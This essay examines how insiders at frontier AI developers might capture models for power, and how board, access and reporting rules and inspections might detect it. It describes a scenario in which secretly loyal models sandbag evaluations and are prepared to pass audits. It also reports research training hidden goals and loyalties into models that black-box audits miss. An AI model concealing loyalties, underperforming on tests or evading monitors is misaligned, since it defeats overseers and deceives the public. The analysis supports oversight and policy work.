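# Government oversight of frontier AI developers as a check on internal capture

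## What internal capture is and why a company's own checks may not stop it

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Laws usually identify such companies by how much computing power they use in training and how much they earn. Their models write software, do research and can work for long stretches with little supervision. Much of the debate about regulation concerns what criminals, hostile states or the models themselves might do. Less has been written about the people who run the companies and what could happen if one of them decided to use the AI to gain power.

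Internal capture means that an insider or small group of insiders at a developer uses its AI to gain power over other people or institutions, or freedom from their control, in breach of the law or the purposes the organisation is accountable for. An insider is anyone with authority or access, from the chief executive to a contractor. A chief executive would capture the company's model by secretly having it trained to nudge government customers towards decisions that suit the executive personally. Asking the model for a better sales plan would not be capture, because that is part of the job.

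Internal capture is sometimes hard to distinguish from ordinary misconduct. An executive who misleads investors also breaks the law for personal gain, but courts and regulators can still punish that years later. Capture can weaken those institutions, so discovering it late does far more harm. Theft by outsiders is easier to distinguish from capture. If a foreign intelligence service steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, the company is the victim and has good reason to call the police. In a case of capture, the people who would call the police may be the culprits or work for them.

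Internal capture differs from what researchers call loss of control, in which an AI system pursues goals that nobody meant it to have. A captured system does what somebody told it to do, so better techniques for making AI obedient do not remove the danger of capture and could help the person giving the orders. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, traces both dangers to internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, including before or without public release. The paper warns that a few people with privileged access could accumulate power undetected, and it reports that rules for internal deployment appeared to be absent.

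### Three risk factors

Anyone who has seized a state so far has needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the ministries running, and any of them could refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the AI strategy institute Forethought, that AI which beats top human experts at weapons design, hacking, persuasion and planning would let a would-be ruler do without most of that help. Company leaders, heads of state and generals could all exploit this.

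One of the report's three risk factors is a workforce of AI systems loyal to a single leader. This loyalty can be open. In one scenario, a company builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want ethical limits too, but management successfully argues that these would hurt productivity. The resulting system will plant a hidden loyalty in the next model if the leader asks, because doing so may be legal.

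A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, trained into a model, to advance one person's or group's interests, and it is a risk factor in its own right. The model appears to serve its users while working for someone else. Researchers have already built small demonstrations, known as sleeper agents, that hide their real goals until they can act on them. In April 2025 Forethought judged that it would be very difficult to plant a secret loyalty in a prominent model without anyone noticing, because the deception was still crude and the technical work required was extensive. Automated AI research would remove much of that protection, and companies are pursuing it openly. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) interprets "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves its own successors, as the core of Anthropic's business plan.

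The remaining factor is exclusive access, where only a few people can use a developer's most capable models. It grows out of ordinary practice, since companies use new models internally for months before releasing them and hold dangerous ones back for longer. In 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to its own staff and selected outside organisations. This was a sensible precaution against criminals, but it also let one company decide who could use the model to defend themselves. Forethought worries more that access could narrow further, so that most employees lose it too while executives keep it.

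These factors reinforce each other. An openly loyal workforce can do the technical work of planting a secret loyalty in a model, and exclusive access to the best AI makes that loyalty harder for anyone else to detect. A secretly loyal model can help its master fully and perform below its ability for everybody else, which makes access to the best AI even more exclusive.

### One route from private access to public power

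Forethought's main company scenario joins these pieces together. With the details that its authors supply along the way, it runs like this:

1. The company finishes a model that is very good at AI research, and restricts it because it is also good at hacking. The chief executive demands unlimited, unmonitored use and gives productivity or legal liability as the reason.
2. AI systems take over the work of the research staff. Fewer people read the training code or know what a particular training run is for.
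3. The chief executive tells those systems to make the next model secretly loyal and to prepare it for the tests that auditors are likely to run. The model can also do badly on purpose in tests of its abilities, so that outsiders underrate it.
4. That model helps to build its successor and passes the loyalty on. The successor does the same.
5. The company sells its models to government agencies and to the contractors who design drones and military software, and the loyalty spreads into what they build.
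6. At a moment of the chief executive's choosing, the order goes out.

The final step may need less force than one would expect. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview from August 2025, Davidson explains that coups tend to succeed by convincing soldiers that the outcome is already settled. He thinks it would be enough for a tenth of a country's military systems to be secretly loyal to the plotters if the rest defaulted to inaction in a constitutional crisis.

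Davidson is much less sure about the middle of the route. A company that planted a loyalty in its AI would leave traces. Somebody might keep a copy of the weights and run a new kind of test on it five years later, and records of the training data might survive. An army also wouldn't put a chatbot directly in charge of its drones. Hundreds of specialised systems would control hundreds of kinds of equipment, and the developer's AI would have to slip a hidden means of control into those systems while military reviewers looked for it. Davidson said this might be impossible. In a cruder variant that avoids the military, a company with a huge lead automates its own factories and later switches them to making weapons.

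Everything before the sale happens inside one company, so even an army that vets its suppliers carefully would start checking only after the loyalty had passed through several generations of models.

### A small real case: Grok's system prompt

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs Grok, a chatbot that answers people publicly on the social network X. Its behaviour depends partly on its system prompt, a set of high-level written instructions. Someone changed that prompt in the early hours of 14 May 2025, according to The Decoder (2025). The same day Grok began telling people about "white genocide" in South Africa. Wiggers (2025), in *xAI blames Grok's obsession with white genocide on an 'unauthorized modification'*, counted dozens of posts that drew such replies, some of them on unrelated subjects.

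xAI gave its explanation on the Thursday, a day after the change. It said that it had reversed an "unauthorized modification" and, in a passage quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), that someone had circumvented its code review. It named nobody. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could review every change, as IT-Online reported. It also promised new checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, and a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock. This was the second such episode in about three months. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* recalls that xAI had blamed an unauthorised change in February too, after Grok briefly censored certain sources.

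So the public could see the problem within the day, and the company answered for it by the next. Later, in July, lawmakers asked xAI what testing it does before an update and whether it had followed a different process on 14 May (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025).

The speed is only partly encouraging, because Grok's replies were public and absurdly off topic, and a prompt is text that a company can restore quickly. Training can instead put a disposition into a model's weights, where nobody can read it directly, and if only insiders use the model, outsiders won't see its answers. The case does show that an insider can alter a widely used model despite a review process, and that this can happen twice at the same company. It does not establish the motive, and inserting a single political talking point is far less serious than a bid for power.

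### Board, staff and access rules

A company's obvious defences against internal capture are a board that can dismiss the chief executive, staff who can refuse to cooperate, and rules on who may use or change a model.

OpenAI's board has tried the strongest of these checks. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023 and said he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Employees revolted, investors pressed for his return, and he was back four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review found a breakdown in trust, and people still dispute what happened. The quarrel was not a case of capture. But whether or not the board was right, directors with clear legal authority could not keep him out once the people the company depended on took his side and the staff used their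 power to bring him back.

Anthropic, which went public on 19 November 2026, has a more elaborate arrangement. It set this out in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains the five classes of stock:

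| Class | Who holds it | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors; the founders also own some | One vote per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total |
| F (a single share) | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote, including elections for directors the trust does not choose |
| T (a single share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
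| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | No votes, except where the law requires them |

No founder controls the F share alone. If a majority of the founders cannot agree, it votes in the same proportions as the public's shares, and it disappears once their holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The trust is supposed to consist of people with no financial stake in Anthropic. Four of its five seats were occupied at the time of the filing, and its members include Ben Bernanke, former chairman of the Federal Reserve.

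On paper, directors whom the founders did not choose could outvote them and dismiss a chief executive who had captured the company's models. That is more than most founder-controlled companies offer, but several details weaken this check. The trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*), so they would probably depend on others to tell them that something was wrong. Anthropic has also used an exemption from stock exchange rules to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the sister of chief executive Dario Amodei, on the committee that handles board nominations, according to a Reuters story in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

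Outsiders cannot fully check how secure Anthropic's trust is, because its governing agreement is not public (loops, 2026). *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous post that makes this point, reviewed the company's charter a few weeks before the listing. At that time the trust had the right to fill four of seven board seats, but one of the four was empty. That vacancy was enough to suspend the trust's majority, because the remaining six directors could split three against three and the chief executive had the right to break a tie. The structure protects Anthropic from impatient investors more reliably than it protects anyone from the founders, and no serious dispute has yet tested it.

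Access rules have a different weakness, because the person they most need to bind can often change them. Employees would find it hard to refuse a chief executive who wanted unrestricted use of a model. Forethought therefore asks for security that holds against the most senior insiders. Several people would have to approve access to any model that lacks safeguards, separate teams would handle separate stages of training, and the company would store a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several places so that it could detect later tampering. Davidson adds that the people who shape a model's character should not be able to read the code used to test it, because they could then train the model to pass the tests.

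Forethought concedes that a determined leader could remove many of these measures. It still thinks they are worth having, because some people would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity, and well-established rules that impose little burden are hard to abolish without a good excuse. This argument is reasonable for opportunists. Against someone patient, the rules help mostly because colleagues notice when a safeguard is removed and wonder why, and there are fewer such colleagues as AI systems take over the work.

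### The sceptical case

There are substantial arguments against this view. Arms manufacturers have long supplied states with weapons. When Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked whether one had ever used its own products to stage a coup, Davidson knew of no example. Companies have occasionally helped to overthrow governments, but they were mostly rich American firms operating in very poor countries, such as the fruit company behind the original "banana republic".

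AI developers also look unusually dependent on other people. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) found $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure in Anthropic's filing (*Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*), and Mowshowitz puts the company's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Such a company needs landlords, chip makers, lenders and courts that enforce contracts, and any of them could hurt it badly. As long as several developers have models of similar strength, none can easily overpower the rest, and an army can buy from more than one. Forethought accepts that the danger is significantly higher when a single project is far ahead.

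Davidson replies that two things have held arms makers back, and that AI could weaken both. Their weapons need soldiers, who have loyalties of their own, but autonomous weapons would not need them. Arms makers also face competition, whereas frontier AI might shrink to one, two or three firms. The point about dependence needs a separate answer. A supplier can cut off a customer it distrusts, but it first needs a reason for distrust, and the owner of a data centre cannot tell from its electricity use whom a model is loyal to. Rivals cannot tell either when a model has only been used inside the company that built it.

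Filan also objected that a chief executive who managed to build a model with a hidden loyalty ought to worry that it was hiding something from the chief executive too. He suggested that even a one in twenty chance of this should deter someone whose life is already comfortable. Davidson was only partly persuaded. He replied that the company could hold back tests it had never trained the model to pass, and that if it was about to release the model anyway, it had already accepted most of that risk. But he granted that a plotter would want to push the model into the military faster than rivals did, and that a real fear of disloyal AI would slow this down.

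The sceptics are probably right that a corporate coup is the hardest version to carry out. Davidson thinks a company faces a much higher technical hurdle than a head of state, who can demand loyal AI openly. Their case is weaker against smaller captures, such as a model that quietly favours one person's interests when advising officials, because these require neither drones nor a monopoly. Their case also relies heavily on governments using their control of the law and of force to restrain a developer, so much depends on whether governments would know when to act and be able to.

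### What oversight from outside needs

To oversee a developer, a government needs to know that a model exists, what it can do, who is using it and what has gone wrong. With Grok, this information came out by accident because its answers were public. When a model is deployed only internally, the information has to come from the company or someone who works there.

A government overseer also needs a way to verify what it is told. The public account of who changed Grok's prompt, and how, rests almost entirely on xAI's statement. Verification is harder when a model has a secret loyalty, because the company's leaders may be lying and its staff may sincerely believe something false.

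An overseer also needs authority, which means both the legal power to make a developer stop and enough practical power to make the order hold. OpenAI's directors had the legal power in 2023 but lacked the practical power. The lawmakers who wrote to xAI could ask questions, but a letter does not oblige a company to change anything.

Oversight also works only if response time is shorter than capture time. Both start at the first observable sign of capture. Response time ends when a government order takes effect, and capture time ends when outsiders can no longer reverse what has happened. The change to Grok's prompt could always be reversed in time, since xAI could restore the old text. But once several generations of models have passed on a loyalty, there may be no clean version to restore, and the AI systems that a government would use to search for the loyalty could have it too.

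## What developers must report to governments

A reporting duty legally requires a developer to tell a government body about its models, risks or incidents. Such duties have applied to frontier developers in the EU since August 2025 and in California since 1 January 2026. They take effect in New York and Illinois on 1 January 2027.

Under these rules, officials regularly learn how companies assess the dangers of weapons, cyberattacks and runaway AI. But on a plain reading, none of the rules requires a company to tell anyone that its chief executive has begun using its best model alone and without safeguards.

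### Three state laws from one template

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, having vetoed a stricter bill the year before. According to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), it was the first frontier AI safety law in the United States. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A company can therefore have duties before it finishes training a model, and even if it never releases it. Most of the duties fall on "large" developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

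New York and Illinois copied these definitions almost word for word. New York's governor signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. A comparison from the American Enterprise Institute, AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), groups all three laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In practice a large developer has to produce these documents:

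- A published framework that explains how the company assesses catastrophic risk and what it does about it. The company must review it every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days.
- A public transparency report whenever the company releases a new or substantially changed model.
- A confidential summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.
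- A report of each "critical safety incident".

Smaller frontier developers must provide only incident reports and a simpler transparency report. The table compares the details, drawn from AGORA's copy of the California law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
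|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but framework and audit from 2028 |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency; incident reports also go to the Attorney General |
| Incident deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company decides, or has reason to believe, that an incident has occurred | 72 hours after the company has reason to believe it |
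| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | Same | Same |
| Summaries of internal-use assessments | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses | Every three months, or another schedule that the office accepts | Every three months, or another schedule that the agency accepts |
| Statement of owners and contacts | None | Every two years | Every year |

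All three laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a model that stays inside the company never triggers a transparency report. But the company's framework must explain how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use and how it reviews its assessments before using a model "extensively internally". Incident reports must state whether internal use was involved, and the quarterly summaries cover only internal use.

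Those summaries are the most promising documents for detecting capture, but the duty to provide them covers only "any assessment" of catastrophic risk that the company has made. If the company has never assessed what its own executives might do, it has nothing to summarise on that subject. The company also does not have to list its internal models, who uses them or what for.

The ownership statements required in New York and Illinois are also limited in how much concentrated control they can expose. A private company must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it, but a publicly traded company must name only those with an interest of 50% or more. Neither law specifies whether votes without a matching financial stake, such as those of the Anthropic founders' F share, count as an "interest".

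### Europe's wider but less certain coverage

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk above 10^25 operations of training, a tenth of the American threshold. A provider has two weeks to notify the European Commission once a model meets that threshold or it becomes clear that it will. Reports of serious incidents go to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, and in some cases to national authorities. Detailed deadlines are in the Code of Practice, which companies can sign as a way of showing that they comply with the Act. They run from 2 to 15 days depending on severity, as Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*

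It is harder to say whether the Act reaches a model that never leaves the company. It covers general-purpose models that a provider places on the market, which seems to exclude internal ones. However, Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, set out a route by which it could apply:

1. A recital in the Act treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service.
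2. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system for the company's own use.
3. Companies normally connect an internal model to tools, code and data before relying on it, and this makes it part of a system.

On this reading, the Act would cover most models that developers use internally for real work. It exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper think that using AI to speed up commercial model development should not qualify. The interpretation is untested. Coverage also appears to depend on use within the EU, so an American developer might avoid it by giving a model only to its American staff.

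When a company markets a model, the Code requires it to give the AI Office a detailed report with test results and a description of how the company has used the model. For a purely internal model, according to Kwon and Casper, regulators mainly get a "high-level description" of the company's safety processes. This is hard to reconcile with their argument about scope, because if internal use counts as placing a model on the market, the detailed report should be due as well. Until the Commission or a court settles the point, a developer has a respectable legal argument for filing less.

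### The federal request

The SI Force, the White House task force on AI announced in October 2026, called that month for developers to report incidents. The call alone does not bind them, because a legal duty to report needs a statute, a regulation or a contract behind it. Congress had passed no general frontier AI law by then. On 9 October, *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026) was still discussing Senator Maria Cantwell's federal framework as a proposal.

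A federal request could still gain legal force through the states. All three state laws let officials designate a federal law, regulation or "guidance document" as a substitute for the state's own incident rules, if it is at least as strict. A developer can then choose to follow the federal document instead, and if it does, breaking the document's terms violates state law. If the SI Force turned its request into detailed guidance, a state could make that guidance enforceable this way, but only against developers that opted in.

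### Whether a seizure of control counts

The quarterly summaries and the incident reports both rest on defined terms, which the three states share almost verbatim. A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following:

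- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evading the control of its developer or user

A violent coup would easily pass the size test but might not match anything on the list. An executive who directs a model through a cyberattack is supervising it, so the clause about unsupervised conduct does not obviously apply.

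How the clause about evading control applies depends on who counts as the developer. Legally, the developer is the company, which acts through its officers. If an engineer plants a secret loyalty without management's knowledge, the resulting model evades the developer's control in the ordinary sense. If the chief executive orders it, the company's lawyers can argue that the developer is in full control. A prosecutor could reply that a chief executive who betrays the company is not acting for it, and that customers who receive skewed advice have lost control as users. That reply seems stronger, but officials could make it only after learning the facts, and until then the company decides what is reportable. The definition therefore works better against a junior insider than against the company's leaders.

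Smaller captures fall below the definition's threshold for harm. For example, a model that quietly tilts its advice to officials in one person's favour may cause no deaths or property damage. New York and Illinois also don't count falls in share value as property damage, so such a plot would not meet the definition even if its discovery made the company's shares worthless.

A *critical safety incident* is narrower in some respects. It includes unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, but only if death or bodily injury results. It also includes harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and a loss of control that causes death or injury. California's legislators chose this focus on harm deliberately. A State Assembly analysis of the bill lists an amendment that limited some incident categories to events that result in harm.

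That amendment matters for internal capture because, if a company catches an employee secretly retraining a model before anyone is hurt, this category does not require a report. Yet a report would be most useful at that early stage. The tampering with Grok's prompt in May 2025 would not have qualified either, because a prompt is not a set of weights and nobody was injured.

One category of reportable incident does not require an injury. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A secretly loyal model that hid its work from the company's security team might meet this description. The earlier problems would still apply, because someone would have to catch the model and then connect its behaviour to a catastrophic risk as the law defines it.

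The EU AI Act defines systemic risk more broadly, to include effects on public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. That definition would easily cover a company's capture of state functions. But the Code of Practice names only four risks that every signatory must examine: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, offensive hacking and harmful manipulation. Manipulation could include a model that steers officials. Companies would have to identify any broader risk of an insider seizing power through their own search for further risks, so executives would be responsible for identifying themselves as a hazard.

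### The gaps that researchers found

Apollo Research concluded that rules for internal deployment were lacking after reviewing more than 20 legal texts in April 2025, before any governor had signed the state laws. In January 2026, Kwon and Casper examined whether and how internal deployment is covered by the EU rules, SB 53, the RAISE Act and the proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. They studied the wording of these texts, so their analysis can show where a duty is missing or vague but not how regulators and companies behave in practice. It also predates the Illinois law.

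The state laws mention internal use, which is an advance on what Apollo found, but they don't define "extensively". It could refer to the number of users, the length of time or how much the company relies on the results. The federal bill has a more basic problem, because its ban on non-compliant deployment applies only when a model leaves the developer's custody. The bill would, however, require developers to hand over code, training data and even model weights on request.

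Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts daily through February with new training, tools and connections. By March the system may be able to do much more, but if the company has classed each change as minor, it does not have to disclose any of them until the next quarterly summary. The EU's Code relies more on events than on dates. It requires an update when capabilities change materially, but the provider decides what is material.

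The information problem is the most serious one for internal capture. A regulator normally establishes that a company is covered and then demands documents. With an internal model, it cannot yet demand the facts it needs to establish coverage. New York's registration rule partly solves this, because the state will at least know which companies to ask, though not which models they have. Kwon and Casper also found no mechanism in the California or New York law for checking that the summaries developers submit are true.

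From 2028, Illinois will require an independent auditor to check whether each large developer has followed its framework. The auditor may see unredacted material, but the state will receive only a redacted copy of the audit report.

Charnock and colleagues, at the research programme MATS, listed what a useful report would contain. They drew on existing research and on what companies already publish about released models, and sorted their questions into capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. A developer would state, for example, how its internal models differ from the public ones, how long they run without human direction and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. It would report every 90 days, or sooner if its use of internal models changed significantly.

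One of the governance questions is who has access to internal models, including the approximate number of employees, their seniority and any tiers of access. According to the paper, the answer could help outsiders judge insider risk and the concentration of control. But this question is not among the four the paper prioritises if companies will not accept the whole list, which cover worrying model behaviour, differences in capability, safety measures and human review of training. That ranking is sensible for accidents, but access should come first when the concern is internal capture.

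### One executive and the reporting forms

Suppose an executive at a large developer wants private use of an unreleased model. Engineers set up an account with access to a version without safeguards and turn off logging. The request would not look very strange, because Kwon and Casper note that developers often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, since researchers sometimes need them. Over the next three months, the executive uses the model to plan how to gain influence over several government agencies.

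| Form | What officials would learn |
|---|---|
| Published framework | The company's general policy on internal use |
| Transparency report | Nothing, because the company has given the model to no third party |
| Quarterly internal-use summary | Nothing, unless the company had assessed the arrangement as a catastrophic risk |
| Critical safety incident report | Nothing, unless the use led to injury or enormous damage, or the model deceived the company's monitors |
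| Owner statement in New York and Illinois | The names of large owners and of contact persons |
| Illinois audit, from 2028 | Possibly a breach of the framework, if the framework restricts such access and the auditor finds the account |
| EU incident report | Nothing, unless serious harm or a serious security breach followed |
| EU model report | A general description of past uses, if the company later markets the model |
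| Proposed federal bill | Potentially a great deal, if officials already knew what to request |
| Charnock and colleagues' full list | That at least one senior person has unrestricted access, if the company answers honestly |

Small changes to the scenario would alter some of these results. If the executive passed the model to a separate company for use in its business, that would probably count as deployment to a third party and require a transparency report. If the model altered security records to hide the account, the deception clause might apply.

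The framework must also describe how the company protects unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfers by "internal or external parties", so legislators did have insiders in mind. If the company had promised in its framework that two people must approve any access without safeguards, the executive's account would break that promise, and failing to follow a framework is itself a violation. But the law does not require the framework to contain such a promise, because the executive in this example used the model without changing or moving its weights. None of the three laws requires a company to report its own breach.

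The most direct remedy would be to ask each developer every quarter who can use its most capable models without the normal safeguards. New York may be able to do this without a new statute. The RAISE Act lets the new office consider additional reporting requirements that would promote safety and transparency, although a developer could object that questions about executives go beyond the law's purpose of preventing catastrophes. California has less room, because the annual review required of its Department of Technology covers only the definitions in SB 53 that determine which models and companies are subject to the law, not the definition of catastrophic risk. *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Ziosi and twelve co-authors (2026), argues that how California applies the law still matters elsewhere.

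An executive could lie in answer to such a question. Charnock and colleagues accept that outsiders would struggle to verify a report, but think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written record can be held against them later. This is plausible for a company that wants to protect its reputation, but much less so for someone who is hiding a bid for power and may not expect to face a regulator later. The question would still be worth asking. At present the executive can stay silent, but if asked, they would have to lie to keep the bid hidden, and either involve the staff who prepare the report or deceive them too.

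### Secrecy and cost

Developers have good reasons to keep some of this information private. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that disclosing the share of computing power a company devotes to internal models could reveal its research strategy and might prompt rivals to speed up their own work. A detailed account of safeguards could help attackers evade them. Companies may also examine themselves less closely if they must publish whatever they find.

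The usual reply is to tell regulators more than the public. Charnock and colleagues suggest short public summaries, with sensitive details going to officials or trusted evaluators through the secure channels auditors already use. Some facts could also become public after a delay. The state laws partly follow this model. They exempt internal-use summaries and incident reports from public records requests, restrict which officials may see the summaries, and allow companies to redact what they publish. For incidents, the public will get only anonymised annual totals, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

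Kwon and Casper point out that banking, nuclear and pharmaceutical regulators routinely handle commercial secrets. They also concede that this takes secure facilities and expert staff, and a state emergency office may have neither at first. A file describing the most capable unreleased models would be a tempting target for spies. That risk is a good reason not to send weights or detailed descriptions of safeguards to several state governments. It matters little for a short list of who has unrestricted access, which would reveal almost nothing about how a model works.

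The complaint about cost comes mainly from people who oppose state regulation more generally. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025), written for the venture capital firm a16z, objects that bills like those in California and New York require complex and costly administrative processes. It also argues that such laws risk violating constitutional limits on how far states can burden commerce beyond their borders. Londono, at the libertarian Cato Institute, wants a single federal law that overrides state laws, arguing that a patchwork of rules is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating".

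The state rules form a patchwork, but so far a fairly mild one. The three states share their main definitions, and a company that meets the 72-hour deadline will also meet California's 15-day one. The federal substitution clauses could reduce the duplication further. Companies with less than $500 million in revenue are exempt from the heaviest duties. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the expense to come at the start, when a company compiles an inventory of its internal models, and later reports to be cheap because they reuse existing test results and safety documents. This is an informed guess, since they did not measure the costs. But if a developer would find it expensive to work out who can use its most dangerous models, it already has a security problem.

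## Inspecting a developer from the inside

An inspector inside the company can compare an executive's answers with records from several teams and computer systems, which are harder to falsify consistently than a single form. For example, if the company reports that 40 people can use a model without safeguards and the inspector finds sessions from a 41st account in the log, the company has to explain the difference.

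### What the records reveal

Forethought asks developers to check their models, training data and training code for secret loyalties, and to share information about how they use computing power. An inspector looking for capture would also want to know who can use which model and what they did with it. Fingerprints of the finished weights, which are short codes calculated from the files, would also help because changing a single number in the weights produces a different code.

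| Record | What it can reveal | Why an inspector shouldn't rely on it alone |
|---|---|---|
| List of who can use which model | An executive or small group with access that other staff lack | It shows permission rather than use, and an account name does not prove who was typing |
| Log of internal use | What people asked a model to do, and when | Someone may have switched logging off or removed entries |
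| Accounts of computing power | Training or heavy use that no approved project explains | The stated purpose may be false, and a small job barely affects the totals |
| Training data and code | Examples or instructions that would teach a model a loyalty | There is too much to read in full, and the copy shown may differ from the one used |
| Fingerprints of weights | Whether the model in use is the one that inspectors examined | A match shows that nothing has changed since, even if the model was already disloyal |

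The executive who set up a private account and turned off its logging would leave an empty log, but the access list might still include the account, and running the model would still have used chips. To hide everything, the executive would need help from the people who run several systems, or from the AI that had replaced them. Some evidence is also outside the company's control. If a developer rents data centres, the owners' bills can confirm how much computing it bought, but not what the computing was for.

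The fingerprint is probably the hardest of these records to fake, if someone outside the company keeps a copy. But it can only reveal changes made after the first fingerprint was taken. If an insider planted a loyalty in the model before then, every later copy would still match.

### A sample of 3,000 sessions

Large developers run far too many sessions for a person to read, so an inspector would have to take a sample. Suppose the log contains a million sessions and one in every 1,000 shows misuse. An inspector who reads 3,000 sessions chosen at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one that shows misuse, because the chance that none of the 3,000 does is 0.999^3,000, or about 0.05.

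That result depends on a complete log. If someone has removed some of the bad sessions, the same sample does much worse:

| Bad sessions missing from the log | Rate among those left | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 | 95% |
| Half | 1 in 2,000 | 78% |
| Nine in ten | 1 in 10,000 | 26% |
| All | None | 0% |

The calculation also assumes that the inspector recognises all the misuse they see. An inspector who recognises only half of it has the same 78% chance as one whose log is missing half the bad sessions.

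Even with a complete log, random sampling would probably miss a careful plotter. Thirty sessions might be enough to plan something serious, and a random sample of 3,000 from a million would include at least one of those thirty only about 9% of the time. An inspector would do better to read every session that ran without safeguards, or every session from the most senior accounts, and sample the rest at random. The inspector should also choose the sample, because a company that picks the sessions can leave out the bad ones without deleting anything.

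### Auditing a model for a secret loyalty

If the loyalty is already in the weights, the inspector has to examine the model itself. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere tested whether this is possible in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue the hidden goal of getting high scores from the automated graders that developers use in training, including by exploiting the graders' mistakes. The model learned from invented documents that such graders favor odd features, such as chocolate in recipes, and it began to add these features even where it had not been rewarded for doing so.

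Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three of them had the weights and the training data, and all three found the hidden goal. They searched the data, provoked the model into unusual behaviour and used sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal activity into parts people can interpret. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find the goal.

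Four teams are a small sample, and an obsession with graders is different from loyalty to a person. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, May 2026) describes a closer test. The researchers trained three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an open model from Alibaba, to each favour one politician. If a user held extreme views and acting on them would help that politician, the model encouraged the user to act, even through violence or sabotage. Otherwise it behaved like an ordinary assistant.

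The training worked equally well at all three sizes. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of new test conversations meant to trigger it, no more than 2.5% of conversations without the trigger, and no more than 1% of conversations about a different politician.

Lamerton and Roger then audited the models from outside, using five techniques that ranged from direct questions to starting the model's answer for it. They gave the auditor different amounts of prior knowledge:

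- An auditor who knew only that the model might have a hidden goal or a secret loyalty found nothing.
- Knowing what triggered the loyalty did not help either.
- Once the auditor knew which politician the model favoured, some techniques exposed the loyalty in up to 17% of attempts.

They also tried Petri, a tool in which an AI agent audits a model by holding whole conversations with it. Without the politician's name, Petri could not reliably distinguish the disloyal models from ordinary ones. Even with both the name and the trigger, its automatic scores did not consistently separate the mid-sized disloyal model from the ordinary version. People could see the difference only by reading the conversations themselves.

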